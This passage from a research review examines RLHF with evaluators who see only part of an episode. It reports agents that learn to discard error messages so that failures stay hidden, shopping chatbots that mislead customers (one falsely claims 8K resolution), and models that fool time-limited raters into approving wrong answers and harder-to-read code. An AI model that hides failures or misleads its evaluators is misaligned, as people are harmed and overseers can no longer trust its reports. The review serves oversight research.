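| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | discards errors (3.0) | discards errors (3.0) | ordinary command (3.5) |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | ordinary command (−2.5) | stops (1) | stops (1) |
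| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | stops (1) | default settings (3.0) | default settings (3.0) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | `--verbose` (2.5) | default settings (3.0) | default settings (3.0) |

The naive learner never found the best policy, while the belief-aware learner found it in three of the four settings. In each experiment, all ten runs produced the same policy.

The theory guarantees the NumPy successes because the choices in that task determine every return. The choices in the CUDA task don't determine every return, so the theory is consistent with the failure in the first row but doesn't explain the success in the second, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck.

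The training method may also help explain this result, because gradient training that starts near zero tends to settle on small rewards. If the evaluator thinks either command is equally likely after a successful installation, then of all the rewards that fit the choices, those with the smallest sum of squares make the agent discard errors in the first setting and stop in the second, as in the experiment. If this is the reason, the success came from a tendency of the training method that is unrelated to what the evaluator values.

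In all three settings where the belief-aware learner did better, its agent looked worse to the evaluator than the naive learner's agent. A company that compared the two training methods by user ratings would therefore pick the naive one in each of them.

The comparison also favours the belief-aware learner by design, because its choice model generated the data and the researchers gave the learner the exact belief matrix. The results confirm that the derivations hold and that ordinary training can find the predicted policies, at least in tasks this small.

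### Where the behaviour switches

Lang and colleagues also kept p at 0.5 and varied r and the evaluator's belief to see when the naive learner's agent changes its behaviour. In the CUDA task, the agent switched from discarding errors to using the ordinary command exactly at the predicted threshold, p_H = 5/(5 + r). The NumPy results matched the predicted threshold except in four cases, where the agent used `--verbose` although the theory predicted it would skip NumPy.

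The likely cause is that no set of state rewards can reproduce all the apparent values in this task. For example, when r = 1 and p_D = 0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.3, the silent log looks worth 3 and `--verbose` looks worth only 2.5, so the agent should stop after Python. But to reproduce the apparent values, the reward for Python would have to be 3 when the log is silent and 1 when failures are visible.

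Suppose the learner compromises on 2. Stopping then scores 2, and a visible failure after Python scores 1. A verbose success can still score 5, so `--verbose` has the highest average, 3. The compromise makes stopping look worse and a failed attempt look better, which would explain why all four mismatches go in the same direction.

### A language model as the evaluator

The evaluator can be a language model instead of a formula. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-70B played a customer asking a shopping chatbot for advice. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the customer had to rely on what the chatbot told them. The customer then bought a product or nothing, and judged which of two such conversations was better. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the feature the customer required was worth −1. A suitable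 product was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

The researchers trained smaller language models as chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose, but the true value of their purchases fell and ended below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot said that two of the products had 8K resolution when none of them did.

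This is good evidence that the problem doesn't depend on the exact choice rule, since nobody programmed the customer to choose by believed return. It is weaker evidence about people, who may be harder or easier to fool than a language model.

Liang and colleagues then had a model simulate the outcome of each purchase and showed the customer that outcome before asking for feedback. Satisfaction and true value now rose together, and true value ended above zero. This method gives the evaluator more information, so the learner doesn't need a belief matrix to correct for what they can't see. It does require a simulator that predicts outcomes reasonably well and whose predictions aren't biased by the chatbot's sales talk.

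### When the learner's beliefs are slightly wrong

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the steps of their method separately, in artificial worlds with 20 to 25 states. For the filter, they generated recordings from a true model and calculated the beliefs at each of 25 steps, once with that model and once with a slightly wrong one. The difference between the two sets of beliefs rose from zero and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. It levelled off higher in worlds with a larger α, which measures how much of an old error carries over to the next step. The final difference was roughly proportional to the error in the model. It stayed below the bound, which the researchers say they built for worst cases and don't claim is tight.

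The researchers next tested learning the model itself from recordings of 200 steps. In each of five worlds, they ran ten trials with 80,000 recordings each, plus 25,000 more for scaling the updates. After 20 rounds, the median error had fallen to 42% of its starting value. With unlimited data it would have fallen to 29%, and the upper bound was 53%.

The bound is fairly close in these simulations, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers kept only worlds that passed checks on whether the method should work, and started each trial near the true model. They point out that this setup can't show how often such worlds occur.

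Only the last test involved an artificial evaluator, which chose according to the correct beliefs. The learner used beliefs with an average error between 0.05 and 0.30. The researchers added this error directly instead of running the filter. They varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000 and repeated each setting 100 times. The error in the learned reward weights fell as the number of comparisons increased, and was generally larger when the learner's beliefs were less accurate.

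These errors also stayed below the bound, but that was almost guaranteed. At the smallest belief error, the part of the bound that more comparisons can't reduce is about 8. The researchers restricted the size of the weights, so the error couldn't have exceeded about 4 by the same measure. The bound is similarly uninformative at the larger belief errors. The trends in the results support the theory, but the bound is too loose for a developer to work out from it how accurate the beliefs need to be.

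### Paying for better-informed labels

A developer who can't estimate the evaluator's beliefs could pay for some judgements from people who see everything. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing these with cheaper judgements based on partial observations, and point to an experiment on a similar trade-off. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained the language model Llama-3 8B to answer questions with two possible answers. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak label produced by a much smaller language model. They trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

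| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With $257, the best plan was to buy roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, spending about half the money on each. The model learned the task from the weak labels until more of them made little difference, then improved further with the correct labels. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct examples were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B, but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model.

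Mallen and Belrose caution that it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts. A more specific problem with partial observation is that the evaluator's mistakes can all favour the same bad behaviour. In the CUDA task with p_H = 0.5, a partially informed evaluator prefers a hidden failure to a visible one 88% of the time, compared with 27% for a fully informed evaluator. If a naive learner pooled their choices, fully informed evaluators would have to make about 62% of these comparisons before the majority favoured the visible failure.

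A learner that knows the belief matrix and which labels come from fully informed evaluators could resolve the ambiguity in the CUDA task with just two kinds of fully informed comparison: a hidden failure against a visible one, and a success with the ordinary command against a success with errors discarded. Full observation of a few well-chosen cases may therefore work best as a supplement to modelling the evaluator's beliefs.

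In later work on cheap labels, too, choosing them well mattered more than having many. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, but 290,000 carefully selected ones were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) score how far each weak label can be trusted and discard the doubtful ones. Models trained on the remaining labels matched, and sometimes beat, models trained on correct labels.

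Other papers use such estimates to decide which cases to pay people to label. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels everything and people correct the labels that are probably wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sends experts the cases where the model is least certain.

This kind of targeting works only if mistaken labels look uncertain. An evaluator who never considers that an agent might hide errors (p_H = 0) prefers a silent log to a visible failure 99% of the time. These choices are confident and consistent, so a program that selects uncertain labels for checking would select few of them. Checking a random sample of episodes in full would be less efficient on average, but it would eventually find hidden failures.

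Limited knowledge does less harm when people know its limits. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) studies questions that no single expert can answer, and has specialists rule out wrong answers in their own fields. The paper derives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy from these weaker labels, and calculates how many are needed to match the precision of ordinary labels. The evaluator in the CUDA task can't restrict their judgment to what they understand, because they have to choose between two logs even if they can't tell what one of them means.

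*When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) analyses a case closer to partial observation, in which a cheap label gives one overall score and an expensive one rates each criterion separately. The cheap label carries information about only one combination of the criteria, so it isn't just a noisier version of the expensive one. The paper derives a sharp boundary between conditions where buying only detailed labels is best and those where a mixture is better. Beyond a certain point, more overall scores can't show how the separate criteria differ, just as comparing more logs that omit a failure can't show how bad the failure is.

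## Experiments with human evaluators

Simulations can't show whether real evaluators form beliefs about what they don't see and then choose based on the return they expect. Researchers have tested parts of this account on people, but have rarely tested them together. The most careful work on how people choose used tasks in which participants saw everything. In studies where participants saw only part of what happened, researchers mostly measured their mistakes rather than their beliefs.

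### Summed reward or regret

To find out what people look for in a clip, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game in which a van moves around a grid of 100 squares. Each move costs $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, and some squares have a coin that adds $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Because these people had learned the rewards, the researchers could calculate what each model predicted without inferring anyone's values.

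The study compared the standard model, in which people add up the rewards in each clip, with the regret model, in which people judge how far the actions fall short of the best ones. Each model had a single fitted reward scale, which plays the role of β, and was tested on held-out choices. The score is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to a person's actual answer, so lower is better. Tossing a coin scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. A score of 0.62 corresponds to a typical probability of 54%, and 0.57 to 57%. Some of the remaining error comes from participants who answered "same", because no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers, but even so, neither model predicts individual choices much better than a coin toss.

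Among pairs of clips whose summed rewards differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more (the rank correlation was about 0.3). They were therefore giving weight to what would happen next, which the clips didn't show. This fits the idea that evaluators choose by expected value. The result doesn't test beliefs about hidden events, because the participants saw everything within the clips. It also can't show whether people judged the driver's decisions or the van's prospects, since the two measures coincide in a game where no action's effect depends on chance.

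The choice of model also affected what a program learned from these people. When trained on roughly 20 to 90 choices, the regret version found a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward version. With several hundred choices or more, both always found one. But without a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers collected only to help it, the summed-reward version did worse than a van moving at random.

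### Changing how people choose

A developer could also keep the choice model fixed and try to get people to choose the way it assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to do this in the same delivery game. The experimenters displayed each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen, taught people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to add up rewards, and which one reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

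| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | yes | no |
| Rewording the question | 9 | yes, slightly | not significantly |

Teaching regret in one game did not carry over to another, possibly because it tired participants, who reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to change, because untrained people's choices in the new game already fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted summed reward.

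Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about the van's prospects, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

Most of these groups had nine or ten people, and the significance tests count each choice separately, even though each person made dozens. A few unusual participants could therefore account for some of the differences. The result for displayed numbers is the most reliable, but a developer who could display the true return wouldn't need human feedback.

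Showing evaluators the return doesn't ensure that they choose the clip with the higher one. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robotics study in which five volunteers saw each clip's return above the animation, as a guide for close cases. In the kind of comparison the paper illustrates, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

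### The shape of the noise

Neither delivery-game study tests whether people's errors follow the logistic curve or whether β is constant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest by also scoring a noiseless rule, under which everyone always picks the clip with the better number. The interventions that clearly worked under the logistic model also made this rule more accurate. The conclusions therefore don't depend on the logistic curve, but this result isn't evidence that the curve is right.

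A proper test would plot how often people pick the better clip against how much better it is, and compare the logistic curve with alternatives such as one that levels off at a constant error rate. It would also have to fit β separately for different people and for easy and hard material.

A learner infers the sizes of rewards from how often evaluators make errors, so it can misjudge rewards if evaluators make more errors on long logs. Suppose two logs differ in value by 2, and evaluators have a β of 1 for short logs and 0.5 for long ones. They pick the better log 88% of the time if the logs are short and 73% of the time if they are long. A learner that assumes β = 1 for all logs would infer a difference of only 1 between the long logs. It might then adjust its estimate of the evaluator's beliefs or values to explain errors caused by fatigue.

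### Beliefs that people attribute to an agent

Boltzmann-rational choice has better support as a model that people apply to others. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people animations of a player searching boxes for the keys to a treasure chest. The player couldn't see into closed boxes and often went to an empty one. After each of 18 scenes, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs, such as which box held the red key, by how likely they would be to say them.

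The researchers' model assumes that the player is Boltzmann-rational, and so tends to take the action the player expects to lead to the chest at the lowest cost. Running this model backwards from the player's path, as Baker and colleagues did, gives the probability that each statement is true. Rankings based on this probability had a correlation of only 0.36 with the participants' average rankings.

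Causal relevance did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. To calculate it, the model changes the player's belief and checks whether the player would still act the same way. If the player walks to box 1, the belief that box 1 holds the blue key explains the walk. The belief that box 2 is empty may be more certain, but it explains little. Adding the probability of the statements raised the correlation only to 0.82. For comparison, the rankings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.94.

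The researchers deliberately used only plausible statements, so there was little difference in probability for the rankings to reflect. The 0.36 therefore doesn't mean that people attribute beliefs carelessly. The researchers also chose their model's weights to maximise the correlations they report, so the correlation of 0.81 might be lower for new scenes.

Ying and colleagues measured what people say an agent believes, whereas the belief matrix contains the evaluator's own beliefs about hidden events. Their model assumes that the onlooker can't see into the closed boxes either, so the participants presumably had their own beliefs about the keys, but nobody asked for them. The study suggests that asking might not reveal such beliefs accurately. If people describe hidden events as they describe other people's beliefs, an evaluator who reads a silent log and explains "what probably happened"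 may give the story that best accounts for the log, not the one they consider most likely.

### Raters with little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on misled evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge the output of two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by current standards, before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 raters had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and the raters could consult the story. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

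These raters didn't provide the feedback for training. For the questions, the reward came either from a model of earlier judges' verdicts on similar arguments (the task-specific reward) or from a model of what users of a public chatbot site preferred (the general reward). For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The researchers chose this reward because their raters checked programs similarly, with two or three simple tests.

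| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong output that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that the models got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. If we treat it as constant, the figures imply that wrong output that a rater approved grew by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points as a share of all output. Approval and overestimation both rose, so the trained models meet the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the original ones.

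Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes for the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model had learned to write code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but it was easier to read and its error was easy to find.

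Lang and Forré distinguish evaluators who lack access to an episode from evaluators who lack the capacity to judge it, and describe these raters as limited in time or competence. The distinction is less clear in practice. At 250 words a minute, the raters could read about a fifth of such a story in three minutes, and three tests showed them only three of a program's possible outputs, so they inferred most of what they judged. But they chose which part to look at, and a learner would have no record of that choice. More time would also have helped them, whereas it would not help someone reading a log without error messages.

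### A dispute about the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that faults in the training code caused much of the effect. In the question task, the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument to be scored, but not the story, so they could reward only what sounded right. The model being trained was given the story, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it found that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to write persuasive arguments.

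They then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full story and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the part with human raters. In the programming task, they found that the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

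According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design. Either way, the reward model's view in this experiment was more seriously blocked than the human raters' view. The question task is therefore a fair illustration of the theory, since a judge who can't see the relevant facts ends up rewarding answers that look good. It is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a developer would normally show the reward model the text in question. The measurements of the raters are still valid, and the raters did accept more wrong answers from these particular models.

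### Shopping with and without hindsight

In a study by Liang and colleagues, people first gave feedback without seeing the outcome. The researchers recruited 200 people to try shopping chatbots that they had trained on a simulated customer's feedback. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants played the customer, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the customer's requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

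| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, although one chatbot left people much better off. A naive learner with only those ratings would have almost no basis for preferring the better chatbot. Satisfaction correlated significantly with the true value of the decision for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

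The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that missing observations distort feedback, because the same people rated the same conversation twice, and buyers had learned one more fact in between. Asking twice doesn't seem to lower ratings by itself, since the average for the other chatbot stayed the same. The study doesn't test the formula for choices, because participants rated one conversation instead of choosing between two, and nobody asked them how likely they had thought the product was to be suitable.

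### Showing people more of what an agent did

Several studies from 2026 vary what people see of an agent's work, which brings them closer to the CUDA log. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review finished tasks that contained an error, either in the instructions or in the agent's work. Participants understood the task better and found more of the errors when they could see a diagram of the agent's steps. Some of the errors could not be detected from the final output alone, however carefully participants read it. Even with the diagram, participants succeeded mainly when they checked several sources against each other.

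A full record isn't enough if people can't digest it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants had a detailed log and screenshots, and could intervene. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out a family's savings on aquarium passes still ended in a wrong answer. One participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

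The researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident with the display that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure had looked reasonable. In the choice model, the display may have moved these people's beliefs further towards the wrong course of events, and their feedback would then reward errors more strongly.

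Finding more errors does not necessarily improve results either. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people worked with two versions of a spreadsheet agent. They detected 2.12 problems per session with the version that explained its steps and let them explore alternatives, and 1.75 with an ordinary version. But they completed the tasks at similar rates, 53% with the first and 50% with the second.

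*From Watching to Steering* (2026) separates the effect of the display from that of the events more cleanly. The study showed ten records of real coding sessions, each either as the agent's usual text log or as a diagram. The 20 participants answered questions about what had happened and what had gone wrong more accurately and more quickly with the diagram. In the theory, the log and the diagram are two observation sequences from the same state sequence, and they lead to different beliefs. A belief matrix estimated for one interface therefore can't simply be reused for another, even with the same agent and evaluators.

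These small studies measure how well people find errors. None had people choose between two runs of an agent, so they don't show whether people who suspect a hidden failure mark a log down by as much as the formula predicts.

### Measuring what evaluators believe

Error rates are a poor substitute for evaluators' beliefs, because they don't show whether a few evaluators are certain of a hidden failure or all of them are slightly suspicious.

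Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence, on a scale from 0% to 100%, but their payments discouraged honest answers. For programs, a rater who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while a rater who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2. Someone with a 60% chance of being right could expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. Claiming certainty paid best however unsure the rater was, and the researchers warn against treating the answers as probabilities. If the payment instead shrank with the square of the distance between the stated probability and the truth, raters would earn the most on average by reporting their actual confidence.

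Purchases are a rougher indication of what the buyer believed. Liang and colleagues score a suitable product at most 1 and an unsuitable one −1, so a buyer who cared about the score must have thought the product was at least 50% likely to be suitable.

An experiment could combine such measurements with choices. Participants would judge CUDA logs by a stated score, equal to the returns in the earlier example. Researchers would estimate each person's β from comparisons of fully explained episodes, and ask how likely a silent log is to hide a failure, using a payment rule that rewards honest answers. A participant with β = 1 who puts that probability at 50% would choose very differently depending on whether they average over the possibilities, picture one at random or assume the worst, so a few dozen comparisons would be enough to distinguish these rules.
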